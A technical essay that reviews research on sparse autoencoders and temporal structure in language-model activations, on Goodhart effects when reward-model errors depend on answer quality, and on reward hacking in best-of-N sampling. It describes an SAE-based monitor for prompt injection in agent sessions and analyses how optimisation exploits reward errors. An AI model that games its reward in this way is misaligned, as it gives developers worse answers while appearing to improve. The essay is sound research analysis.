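Feature hedging happens when an SAE has too few latents to give every feature its own. Suppose it has a latent for football but none for stadiums. Texts about football mention stadiums more often than other texts do, so tilting the football latent towards the stadium direction lowers the average reconstruction error. The latent then also responds a little to text about a concert in a stadium.

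Chanin and Garriga-Alonso demonstrated hedging by training SAEs with only 25 latents on their 50-feature data. The best L0 fell to about 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most frequent. Even at that L0, the latents contained parts of features that had no latent of their own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard the mixing at low L0 as another form of hedging. Hedging can occur with weak correlations, whereas absorption requires a very strong one, such as one concept implying another.

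### The objective as a prior over positions

Researchers usually train SAEs on shuffled tokens, so an SAE never sees which activation came after which. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, worked out what this implies as an assumption about text. Over a text of T tokens, the objective is to minimise

Σₜ ( ‖xₜ − Dzₜ‖² + λR(zₜ) )

where D holds the latents' directions and zₜ holds the latents at position t. Minimising this sum is the same as maximising the exponential of its negative, which is

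Πₜ exp(−‖xₜ − Dzₜ‖²) × Πₜ exp(−λR(zₜ))

In Bayesian terms, the first product is a likelihood, the probability of the activations given the latents, assuming normally distributed errors. The second is a prior, the probability of the latents before observing the activations. The prior has the same factor for each position, so it treats the latents at different positions as independent and identically distributed. Under this prior, a latent for wizards is as likely to be active halfway through a Harry Potter novel as halfway through a recipe.

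When R is a sum of absolute values, the prior also splits into one factor for each latent, so under the same reading the concepts are assumed to be independent of one another as well as over time.

Because the prior is the same at every position, the number of active latents also follows one fixed distribution, regardless of position or which latents were active at earlier tokens. The number can vary from token to token, but under this prior it does not tend to grow as a text introduces more people, places and events.

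Lubana and colleagues then consider an SAE that may use only K latents at a time, on activations that can vary in m directions near some point. They prove that if K is no larger than m and the reconstruction error is low, some points close to one another must activate different sets of latents. For example, imagine activations spread over a small patch of a surface, so m is 2, and an SAE that may use one latent at a time. Each latent can only cover a line, so it takes many latents to cover the patch, and two neighbouring points on different lines activate different ones. A researcher would see two unrelated latents and might conclude that the model was in two different states, even though its activations had hardly changed.

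### How activations change along a text

Lubana and colleagues compared the prior with activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on a large collection of web pages, books, code and other text. They first estimated the intrinsic dimension at each position, which is roughly the number of directions the activations spread over. They scaled the activations at the same position in many texts to length one and computed 1/tr(C²), where C is the average of xxᵀ over the scaled activations x. This equals k if the activations spread evenly over k perpendicular directions. The estimate rose steadily with position, but it stayed nearly constant in a stationary surrogate that they made by shuffling the positions within each text.

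This refutes the idea that activations have the same distribution at every position. It is weaker evidence for Lubana and colleagues' interpretation that later tokens need more latents. The estimate pools many texts, so it would also rise if each activation contained a single concept but later positions drew on a wider range. In that case a constant L0 would be fine.

They also measured the cosine similarity between each activation and those 5 to 20 tokens earlier. In stationary data this similarity would depend only on the distance between the tokens, but in both models it also depended on their position in the text.

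Finally, they measured how much of an activation is predictable from its context by projecting it onto the span of the preceding activations. A context of 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance. Some of this comes from having as many as 500 vectors. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, 500 random directions would explain about 22% of the variance of activations that spread evenly in all directions, and real activations are less evenly spread. But the result is still far more than one would expect if each token's activation were independent of those before it.

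Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, used a stricter control. They joined sentences from different documents, which keeps the connections within each sentence but removes the continuity between sentences. Then they measured how strongly activations still point along a latent's direction in the tokens after it was active. This signal fell as a power of the distance, with an exponent of about 0.32 in real documents and about 0.9 in shuffled ones. At those rates, the signal 64 tokens after a latent is active is 26% as strong as it was after one token in a real document, compared with 2–3% in a shuffled one. The long-lasting part of the signal therefore comes from the document as a whole.

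### Three ways to build in time

Temporal Feature Analysis, which Lubana and colleagues introduced, splits each activation into two parts:

xₜ ≈ D(z_pred,ₜ + z_new,ₜ)

An attention layer, the component that language models use to draw information from earlier text, computes the predictable part from earlier activations. An ordinary SAE encodes what is left, and only this new part has to be sparse and independent over time. Lubana and colleagues note that this is still an assumption and may be false.

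The method reconstructed activations about as well as standard SAEs did, and its predictable part captured structure that the standard latents missed. One test used sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is the verb. Grouping the words by the similarity of their standard latents gave the misleading reading, with "old man" as a phrase, while grouping them by the predictable part gave the correct one. Lubana and colleagues then separated the slowly changing part of the activations from the quickly changing part, and scored how closely each code resembled them on a scale from 0 to 1. Standard SAEs scored about 0.36 for the slow part and 0.54 for the fast part, while the predictable part scored 0.75 for the slow part and 0.18 for the fast part.

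The predictable part is not sparse, so it can't be read as a short list of concepts. Training on Llama was sometimes unstable until the researchers changed how the new part selects its latents. In a late layer of Llama, the predictable part no longer dominated. The researchers suggest that late layers discard context to choose the next word. If so, the assumptions behind standard SAEs may be right for those layers.

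Bhalla and colleagues kept the code sparse and changed the training objective. Their Temporal SAE reserves 20% of its latents for high-level content. An extra term in the objective encourages these latents to be similar on neighbouring tokens of one text and different across texts. If the term encouraged only similarity, latents that never changed would satisfy it. The Temporal SAE predicted the subject of an exam question, and which question a token came from, much better than standard SAEs did, with little or no loss in predicting parts of speech.

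Using the Temporal SAE on the human preference data, Bhalla and colleagues found latents for crime and violence in the answers that raters rejected. They also found latents for formal language and quotations, which led them to an accidental pattern in the data. Raters often had to choose between a harmful answer and a useless one, and they preferred the useless one, which was usually shorter. A model trained on these choices could learn to prefer short answers. A standard SAE of similar design mostly produced irrelevant labels, such as bicycle components.

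The drawbacks were small. On Gemma, the Temporal SAE explained 75% of the variance, compared with 75–76% for standard SAEs. On a smaller model, Pythia-160M, its latents were slightly harder to explain, but the difference was well within the spread of the scores. The choice of which earlier token to compare each token with had a larger effect. When Bhalla and colleagues used a random earlier token instead of the previous one, the SAE got better at identifying the question (by 0.11) and worse at identifying parts of speech (by 0.10). Some latents also stayed active after the text had moved on to an unrelated subject.

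In both methods the designer decides in advance which part of the code should be slow. Luo and colleagues let training decide. In their Persistent SAE, each latent j has a state h that carries over from one token to the next:

hⱼ(t) = λⱼhⱼ(t − 1) + (1 − λⱼ)aⱼ(t)

Here aⱼ(t) is the latent's sparse activation at the current token, and λⱼ is a learned number between 0 and 0.999. A latent with λⱼ near zero follows the current token, and one with a large λⱼ averages over many tokens. The autoencoder reconstructs its input from the states. Training gave most latents a small λ and a few a large one, and this distribution hardly depended on the starting values of λ. The slowest latents tracked the subject of a text almost as well as latents that Luo and colleagues had picked using subject labels.

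The slow latents were harder to explain, though. Luo and colleagues had a language model describe each latent and then predict from the description where the latent would be active. On Gemma the score was 0.79 for the slowest 1% of latents and 0.89 for the fastest half. The states are also much less sparse than the activations that feed them. Luo and colleagues compared the methods on Gemma with the same number of latents and training tokens:

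| Method | Variance explained | Explanation score | Non-zero entries used per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard BatchTopK SAE | 0.73 | 0.87 | 20 |
| Temporal SAE | 0.70 | 0.85 | 20 |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | 0.62 | 0.78 (new part only) | about 3,700 |
| Persistent SAE | 0.73 | 0.85 | about 560 |

Most of the 560 entries are small remnants of earlier activations. Limited to its 20 largest entries, the Persistent SAE explained 69% of the variance, compared with 72% for the standard SAE under the same limit. The low score for Temporal Feature Analysis conflicts with Lubana and colleagues' own result, which used twice as much training data. Luo and colleagues were also testing a competitor to their own method, which makes the ranking less certain.

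### Whether the violated prior does harm

Using a penalty doesn't commit a researcher to a belief about the data. Statisticians often shrink regression coefficients towards zero because this improves predictions, without believing that the true coefficients cluster there. Similarly, someone can train an SAE with a sparsity penalty without believing that words in a text are independent. The penalty only discourages some solutions, and each activation already contains information about the context, so the SAE's latents can still be correlated over time if that fits the data better.

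Several of the measurements support this objection. The five-feature SAE recovered correlated features perfectly when its L0 was right, and standard SAEs reconstruct activations about as well as the temporal ones do. Luo and colleagues also tested directly whether standard SAEs lose information by ignoring the past. They added the latents from an earlier token to the reconstruction of a later one, with a learned weight for each latent. This removed at most 0.89% of the reconstruction error, and only about 0.4% on Gemma. The reduction was tiny but real, since latents from the shuffled documents removed none of the error.

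These results are mostly about reconstruction, but researchers want to read the latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's low-L0 SAE reconstructed better than the correct one even though all its latents were wrong. A penalty can also change which concepts an SAE finds without changing how well it reconstructs. Bhalla and colleagues compared their Temporal SAE with one of their standard SAEs, which had a similar design and training data. On Gemma, the two explained the same share of the variance. The main difference between them was the Temporal SAE's penalty, which compares neighbouring tokens, and it had a large effect on how well the latents revealed the subject of a text.

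Some of the evidence against standard SAEs is less persuasive than it looks, because several tests reward smoothness, which the temporal methods have by design. In one example, Luo and colleagues measured how much more alike tokens are within a subject than across subjects. The gap was 0.57 for the states of the slow latents but only 0.03 for the activations that feed those states, so averaging over neighbouring tokens produced nearly all of the gap. But Luo and colleagues also report that adding averaging to an SAE after training worked less well than learning the latents and their timescales together, so averaging doesn't fully explain the method's results.

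Interventions are a better test, because smoothness alone won't change a model's output in the right way. Lubana and colleagues gave Gemma a random walk over a grid of nine words, from which the model learned which words were neighbours. They edited the final activation to move the model to a different place on the grid. Edits based on the predictable part changed the next-word predictions correctly for four of the nine words, while those based on standard latents had essentially no success.

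The test closest to a safety application concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. Luo and colleagues ran recorded agent sessions through Gemma, which acted as a monitor, and trained a simple classifier on its latents at the end of the suspicious text. They used only failed attacks, so the classifier couldn't rely on seeing the agent do something malicious. They then applied the same classifier up to 350 tokens later. Standard SAEs and the fast latents gave the strongest signal at the end of the suspicious text, but their accuracy fell towards chance further on, while the slow latents kept a clearer signal. Pushing Gemma's activations along the slow latents' directions also had the largest and most consistent effect on whether it reported an injection, though they did not test any effect on the agent itself.

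The states probably don't carry the signal that far on their own. Among the Gemma latents that Luo and colleagues list as examples, the largest λ is 0.918. At that value, a state halves every eight tokens and almost nothing is left after 350. For a latent like that, new activations must keep renewing the signal, so Gemma's own activations still contain some trace of the injection. Luo and colleagues also suggest that renewed activation contributes. A standard SAE reads the same activations, so if a classifier trained on its latents raises no alarm late in a session, that is only weak evidence that the model has forgotten the attack.

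## Reward errors assumed independent of quality

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers train language models on a score that stands in for quality. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Many theoretical results about this training assume that the reward model's errors are independent of how good an answer is. Under that assumption, optimizing the score can fail to improve answers but never makes them worse on average than they were before. Without it, quality can rise, stay the same or fall without limit, even when the amount of error is the same.

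### Utility plus error

The usual model writes an answer's proxy reward U as its true utility V plus an error X:

U = V + X

A simple way to represent optimisation is to keep only the answers whose proxy reward is at least t, and then raise t. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In this model it becomes a question about what happens to

E[V | U ≥ t],

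the average utility of the answers that pass, as t grows.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, distinguish four outcomes as the threshold rises. With no Goodhart effect, utility rises to its maximum and stays positively correlated with the proxy among the answers that pass. In the benign case, utility still rises to its maximum, but this correlation fades to zero. In the weak case, average utility stays below some level short of the maximum, however high the threshold. In the strong case, average utility falls to its minimum.

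A training run in *Better Call Reward* (2026) looks like the weak case. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, a legal reasoning model's proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while its true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward averaged 0.03.

Independence rules out the strong case whenever average utility starts above its minimum. An answer with utility v passes the threshold t if its error is at least t − v. If the error doesn't depend on v, the chance of passing never falls as v rises, so E[V | U ≥ t] is never below the ordinary average E[V]. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a 2023 blog post that later grew into a conference paper, sets this proof as an exercise. A theorist who assumes independence has therefore already excluded the possibility that optimising the proxy lowers average utility.

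Within that limit, the tails decide what happens. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked through several combinations of independent utility and error:

| True utility | Error | Among the highest proxy scores |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Utility rises, then stays constant |
| Normal | Normal | Correlation with the proxy fades, but very slowly |
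| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | Utility rises, then falls back to its ordinary average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The proxy is an excellent guide |
| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail | Utility is negatively correlated with the proxy |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" to describe a negative correlation among the top scores. This condition is milder than the later definition, because average utility can fall from its peak without dropping below where it started.

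They also suggest a rule of thumb for power-law errors. If the proxy and true utility have an overall correlation of ρ, selecting a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.9, this means keeping at least the top 49%. Safely selecting only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

### Unlimited reward at almost no KL cost

Developers rarely let training chase the reward model freely. They usually add a KL penalty, a cost on how far the trained model moves from the one it started as. If P is the trained model's distribution over answers and Q is the starting model's, the divergence is

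KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

and training maximises the average proxy reward minus β times this quantity. The hope is that the reward model is accurate on answers like those it has seen, so staying close to the starting model keeps its errors small.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this can fail completely. Suppose the starting model's proxy reward exceeds x with probability 1/x², for every x above 1. Its average is 2, and one answer in a trillion scores above a million. Now consider a policy (a way of choosing answers) that gives one of these extreme answers once in every thousand attempts and otherwise behaves as before. Answers above a million average two million, so the mean proxy reward rises by about 2,000. The KL divergence is only

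0.001 × ln(0.001 / 10⁻¹²) + 0.999 × ln(0.999) ≈ 0.02

If a more extreme policy once in 100,000 attempts picks an answer that scores above a billion, the mean rises by about 20,000 and the divergence falls to about 0.0003. The penalty grows with the logarithm of how much more likely the policy makes an answer, and in a heavy tail this logarithm grows more slowly than the reward. Kwa and colleagues show that if a proxy reward is heavy-tailed and has a finite mean, then for any target average reward and any positive limit on KL divergence, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

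This can't happen with a light tail. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a standard bound for normally distributed rewards, under which a divergence of K can raise the mean by at most √(2K) standard deviations. At K = 0.02, that is 0.2 standard deviations. If true utility is normal and the heavy tail comes entirely from the error, the bound applies to utility, so the first policy above would gain 2,000 units of proxy reward while its true utility could hardly change.

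In what Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart, proxy reward grows without limit but utility ends up no higher than the starting model's. Someone checking the policy's answers might not notice, because 999 of every 1,000 come from essentially the same distribution as the starting model's answers.

The proof requires a heavy-tailed proxy reward and a light-tailed utility, but it does not assume independence. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* points out that if utility is also heavy-tailed, a small divergence no longer limits how much utility can change, and it could even fall to minus infinity.

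But the theorem only shows that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to increase reward and divergence together, which might still raise utility. They are more worried about set-ups that cap the divergence or adjust β to hold it at a target. Once the proxy reward is very large, making the rare extreme answers more extreme raises it more than improving the ordinary ones does.

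A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objected to the word "catastrophic", writing that ending up where one started isn't very bad and that a company could read the theorem as a promise that optimisation does no harm. The reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses a skill entirely, and that the researchers wanted to see how much can go wrong even when errors are independent. They considered dependent errors more important overall but harder to model simply.

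Known remedies for the heavy-tailed case include keeping the reward within fixed bounds, limiting how much more likely training can make any single answer, and replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared probability ratio instead of its logarithm. For the policy that gives a million-point answer once in a thousand attempts, the KL divergence is 0.02 but the chi-squared divergence is about a million. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues have proved that limiting the chi-squared divergence bounds the gap between proxy and true reward, provided the two are sufficiently correlated to begin with. However, this limit also prevents the trained model from becoming vastly more likely than the starting model to do very good things. Bounding the reward can also discard useful information. For example, an agent that trades shares faces heavy-tailed profits and losses, and a clipped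 reward treats the largest ones the same as those at the limit.

### What light tails and independence promise

When errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, the result is as encouraging as the heavy-tailed one is alarming. The policy that maximises proxy reward minus β times the divergence multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor proportional to exp(U/β). Since U = V + X,

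exp(U/β) = exp(V/β) × exp(X/β)

If V and X are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V, so utility ends up exactly as it would if the developers had trained on true utility with the same β. For a normal V with a variance of 1, the average of V is 1/β, which grows without limit as the penalty shrinks. Kwa and colleagues state the general result for any light-tailed error and any light-tailed, unbounded utility. Some of the divergence goes toward increasing the error instead of utility, but developers can still get as much utility as they like by allowing more divergence.

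If an answer's utility V and its reward error X are dependent, the argument fails at the second factor. Favouring answers with large errors then also changes the utility of the answers chosen, and the algebra doesn't determine whether that utility rises or falls.

### Measured tails and a puzzle

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random text looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on Llama's text. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, because one outlier could indicate a heavy tail but the Hill estimator, a standard estimate of tail thickness, was consistent with a light one.

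Sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scores as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, against 0.33 for Llama's ordinary output. A policy that gave this sequence 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02 but add 13 units of divergence, because Llama would almost never write it. In the heavy-tailed example, by contrast, gains required little divergence.

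These measurements are of the proxy reward, not its error, and two heavy-tailed quantities can in principle add up to a light-tailed one, though Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely. There are also more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so neither the samples nor the search could rule out a rare extreme score.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent, more optimisation should always help. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had already seen it hurt. They let a large reward model play the part of the human judges, so that they could measure "true" utility exactly, and trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices. As training moved the language model away from its starting point, the true score rose and then fell. With reinforcement learning, the curve was close to

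R = d(α − β ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the penalty). On this curve the true score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the whole gain has gone by the time d is e times larger, or about 7.4 times the divergence. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the curve. It only stopped training at an earlier point along it, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings.

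They had also noticed the conflict with the independence model. If utility and error are normal and independent, then at any given proxy score the utility above average is a fixed share of the score above average:

Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

Utility then always rises with the score. Since it fell in their experiments, they concluded that something else must be going on.

Kwa and colleagues attribute the mismatch to dependence between error and utility, since answers that exploit the proxy's errors may have features that make them worse. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models, which Gao and colleagues used, might have heavier tails than the open models. The two explanations differ in how far they allow utility to fall. Independent heavy-tailed errors can make utility fall back to the starting model's level, but no lower. If utility keeps falling below that level, as the fitted curve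 implies, the errors cannot have been independent, regardless of how heavy their tails were.

### An unbiased error that caps utility

Without the independence assumption, the good result can fail even if the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which true utility V is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero when V is outside that range.

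At high thresholds, nearly all the answers that pass this proxy are middling ones with large errors. This happens even though the errors average zero for good and bad answers alike, the proxy's correlation with true utility is 0.52, and it scores the best answers without error. An answer can reach a high threshold t in only two ways. It can have a true utility of at least t, with a probability that shrinks roughly as exp(−t²/2), or it can have a middling utility and a large error, with a probability that shrinks more slowly, roughly as exp(−t²/8).

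Kwa and colleagues print the limit of E[V | U ≥ t] as 0. It is actually 1. For v between −1 and 1, the chance that the error makes up the difference is roughly proportional to

exp(−(t − v)²/8) = exp(−t²/8) × exp(tv/4) × exp(−v²/8)

The first factor is the same for every v and the last hardly varies, but the middle one increasingly favours larger values of v as t grows. The selected answers therefore crowd towards the top of the middle range, at v = 1. Calculating the averages directly gives the following, beside the values for an error that has variance 4 everywhere and is independent of utility:

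| Threshold t | Average utility, counterexample | Average utility, independent error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 20.0 |

The mistake doesn't affect the point of the example. If error were independent of quality, utility would grow without bound, but its limit here is at most 1, which makes this a weak Goodhart effect. Utility also falls by more than half as the proxy threshold rises from 1 to 4, even though every distribution is light-tailed.

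Removing errors from the proxy can make its top-scoring answers worse. The counterexample takes the independent model and removes the errors on the very best and very worst answers. In the independent model, high scores go to good answers partly because the proxy overrates good answers as much as mediocre ones. Once the proxy rates the best answers accurately, they no longer get inflated scores, and overrated mediocre answers outscore them.

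El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a worse case. The reward error in their example averages zero and has the same variance at every level of utility, so it passes an even stricter check than the one above. Only the thickness of the error's tail varies, and it is thickest where utility is most negative. As the threshold rises, a growing share of the answers that pass come from the region where extreme errors are most likely, and average utility goes to minus infinity. A developer who had verified that a reward model was unbiased and equally noisy on good and bad answers would have no warning of this failure.

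### Normal errors that move with quality

Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped independence in the most familiar setting, where utility and error are jointly normal with mean zero. Let a be the variance of utility, b the variance of the error, and c their covariance, which is negative if the proxy tends to overrate bad answers and underrate good ones. For large t,

E[V | U ≥ t] ≈ t(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

The fraction is the covariance of U and V, a + c, divided by the variance of U, which is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of V from U. Most answers that pass a high threshold t only just pass it, so their average utility is the slope times t.

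| Variance of utility, a | Variance of error, b | Covariance, c | Average utility at a high threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.2t |
| 1 | 4 | −1.5 | −0.25t |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.8t |
| 4 | 1 | −1.5 | 1.25t |

In the first two rows, raising the threshold by 10 raises average utility by 2 when errors are independent of quality, but lowers it by 2.5 when the covariance is −1.5. In the second case, average utility keeps falling without limit as the threshold rises. The tails are normal in both rows, so they don't explain the difference.

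Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude instead that dependence between utility and error does not change the nature of the effect when both have light tails. Their main lemma assumes that the variance of utility, a, is greater than the variance of the error, b. The covariance, c, cannot exceed √(ab) in size, which is less than a when a > b. So a + c is always positive and utility always rises, which rules out the reversal. Their appendix restates the lemma without this assumption, and the formula there gives the negative slope.

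The assumption also affects their claim that a negative covariance is good for utility. The last two rows of the table are consistent with this claim, since the slope rises from 0.8 to 1.25. Most of this rise comes from comparing the two cases at the same threshold, even though fewer answers score that high when the covariance is negative. If we instead select the same small fraction of answers in both cases, average utility is nearly the same, at about 1.79 and 1.77 for each standard deviation of the proxy. When the error varies more than utility does, a negative covariance lowers average utility in both comparisons.

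Still, this particular reversal would be easy to catch. In the second row, the proxy and true utility have a correlation of −0.35 across all answers, so even a modest sample of human ratings would show that the reward model tends to score worse answers higher. Jointly normal variables have the same linear relationship everywhere, so they can't reproduce the pattern Gao and colleagues saw, in which optimizing the proxy helps at first and hurts later. That pattern requires error and utility to be related differently at high scores than at ordinary ones, as they are in Kwa and colleagues' counterexample.

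### A heavy tail tied to low utility

Majka and El-Mhamdi's other example has a heavy-tailed error. Utility is exponential, with a minimum of 0 and an average of 1. The error follows a power law with minimum η and exponent k, so it exceeds x with probability (η/x)^k. A larger k means a lighter tail. If utility and error are independent, catastrophic Goodhart applies. As the threshold rises, almost every answer that passes does so because of a huge error, and average utility among them returns to 1.

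They then tie the error to utility. For an answer with utility v, the error exceeds x with probability

exp(−v((x/η)^k − 1))

Averaged over all answers, this still gives (η/x)^k, so the error has exactly the same distribution as before. But a large error is now almost impossible unless v is close to zero. Among the answers with an error above x, average utility is (η/x)^k, and since large errors account for nearly all the high scores,

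E[V | U ≥ t] ≈ (η/t)^k

Utility falls to its minimum, the strong outcome. With η = 1 and a threshold of 100, average utility is about 0.0001 when k = 2 and 0.00000001 when k = 4. If the errors were independent of quality, it would be about 1 in both cases.

Under this coupling, lighter-tailed errors are more harmful. A lighter tail makes an error of 100 rarer, and only answers with even lower utility than under a heavier tail can have one. This contradicts the usual advice, drawn from the independent case, that lighter-tailed errors are safer.

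The opposite rule is not a safe replacement for the old one, because the result depends on the coupling that Majka and El-Mhamdi chose. Suppose we take the same two distributions and pair the largest errors with the best answers, the next largest with the next best, and so on. Selecting for a high proxy score would then select the best answers, and utility would rise without limit. The separate distributions of utility and error are the same in all three cases, so measuring the tails alone could not distinguish them.

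*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), which argues for limits on how hard developers optimise general-purpose AI, cites two papers (El-Mhamdi and Hoang; Majka and El-Mhamdi) for the claim that the outcome depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between proxy and goal. The theorems in those papers show this when the discrepancy is independent of the goal, a condition the claim leaves out.

### Why real errors would depend on quality

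The researchers who assumed independence did not believe it, and *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives a reason to expect dependence. Complicated, highly optimised plans tend to have larger effects, good or bad, and are also harder to judge, so utility and error should both vary more among such plans. Dependence can also be favourable, since a formal mathematical proof may be both an excellent answer and one that a computer can check without error.

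A reviewer of the post thought independence was implausible for a more basic reason. People choose a proxy because it works in ordinary circumstances, and they worry that it may stop working elsewhere. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world filled mostly with smiling dummies. An expert's good opinion of a research proposal is usually some evidence of its quality, but not if the proposal is written to manipulate the expert. The error in these cases doesn't behave like random noise added to the truth.

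Gao and colleagues explain their curves in much the same way. Suppose longer answers are always better in the reward model's training data. The reward model learns to prefer length, and training against it then produces answers far longer than any in those data, where extra length no longer helps. The reward model's errors are then largest on the answers that this training favors. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise describes proxy reward as tracking real quality early in training and diverging from it once the model's outputs no longer resemble the reward model's training data.

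*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the reward as a weighted sum of true acceptability and a spurious component. If the two are correlated in the preference data but not in deployment, optimising the reward can move the model towards outputs that score well only on the spurious component. In the paper's example with two possible outputs, training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward had looked predictive.

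El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated recommendation algorithms choosing content for a user whose tastes shift towards whatever they have already seen. The proxy for user satisfaction was wrong because it underestimated this shift. Over 100,000 candidate algorithms, the proxy and the true satisfaction score had a correlation of 0.8. The best algorithm had a true score of 56,539, while the one with the highest proxy score had a true score of 986. They don't consider such a simple simulation compelling evidence about real platforms, but it shows that the candidate with the highest proxy score can be poor even when the overall correlation is high.

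Simple independence assumptions can still predict part of what happens. Aouad and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their theory treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from one normal distribution, and predicts that the best achievable gain grows as √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, this formula accounted for 95–99% of the variation in the peak true reward. For the smallest proxies, ln M fitted about as well as √(ln M). They chose the amount of optimisation that gave each proxy its highest true reward, so the fit describes how high the true reward gets before it falls, and doesn't test how the errors affect it afterwards.

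## Picking the best of many answers

A developer can also use a reward model without training the language model on it. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. If the scores of right and wrong answers have the same spread and right answers score higher on average, increasing N always raises accuracy. If the scores of wrong answers have the larger spread, accuracy can rise at first and then fall towards zero as N grows. A developer cannot distinguish these cases by pooling all the scores and measuring the tail of the combined distribution.

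### A contest between two top scores

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, start from the fact that best-of-N succeeds only when the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. If scores are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of n scores is roughly

μ + σ√(2 ln n)

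The square root is about 2.1 for ten answers and 4.3 for 10,000. A higher mean therefore gives right answers a fixed advantage, while the effect of a larger spread grows with N.

Going from one answer to two changes accuracy by p(1 − p)(2q − 1), where p is the chance that a single answer is right and q is the chance that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one. The second answer helps if q is above one half, which for normal scores means that right answers have the higher mean. The means therefore decide how accuracy starts to change, and the spreads decide where it ends up:

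| Higher average score | Larger spread | Accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Right answers, or equal | Rises towards 100% |
| Wrong answers | Right answers | Falls, then rises towards 100% |
| Right answers | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls towards zero |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers, or equal | Falls towards zero |

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) had described the same four patterns for true reward in general. It defines inference-time reward hacking as a fall in true reward beyond some threshold while the proxy reward and the divergence from the original model keep rising. The third row is the case that could surprise a developer, because a test with few answers gives an encouraging result.

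### When accuracy turns

Yano and colleagues estimate the turning point by setting the two top scores equal. With subscripts c for correct and w for wrong, this gives

n* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) )

If the means differ by 1 and the spreads by 0.25, the estimated turn n* is e⁸, or about 3,000 answers. Doubling the difference in spread to 0.5 lowers n* to e², or about 7 answers.

The estimate is rough, as an exact calculation shows. Suppose half of all answers are right, and their scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Wrong answers have a mean of 0. The table gives the accuracy of best-of-N for three spreads of the wrong answers' scores:

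| N | Spread 1 | Spread 1.25 | Spread 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 76% | 70% | 65% |
| 30 | 90% | 74% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 67% | 21% |
| 50,000 | 99% | 50% | 2% |

All three columns rise between N = 1 and N = 5, so a developer who stopped testing at N = 5 would have little reason to expect 97% in one column and 21% in another at N = 1,000.

With a spread of 1.25, accuracy peaks at about N = 30, while the formula gives 3,000. At N = 3,000, accuracy has fallen to 63%, and it returns to the level of a single answer only near N = 50,000. With a spread of 1.5, accuracy peaks at N = 5, close to the formula's 7. Yano and colleagues describe n* as an approximate crossover between the top scores, not as the best number of answers.

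### Scores from real reward models

Yano and colleagues tested the theory on 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers per pair. The problems came from mathematics, formal proof and programming. They reported score statistics for three sets of mathematics answers, each scored by six reward models. Right answers had the higher mean score in all 18 cases, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. For individual problems, 71% of cases met the normal-distribution condition for reward hacking.

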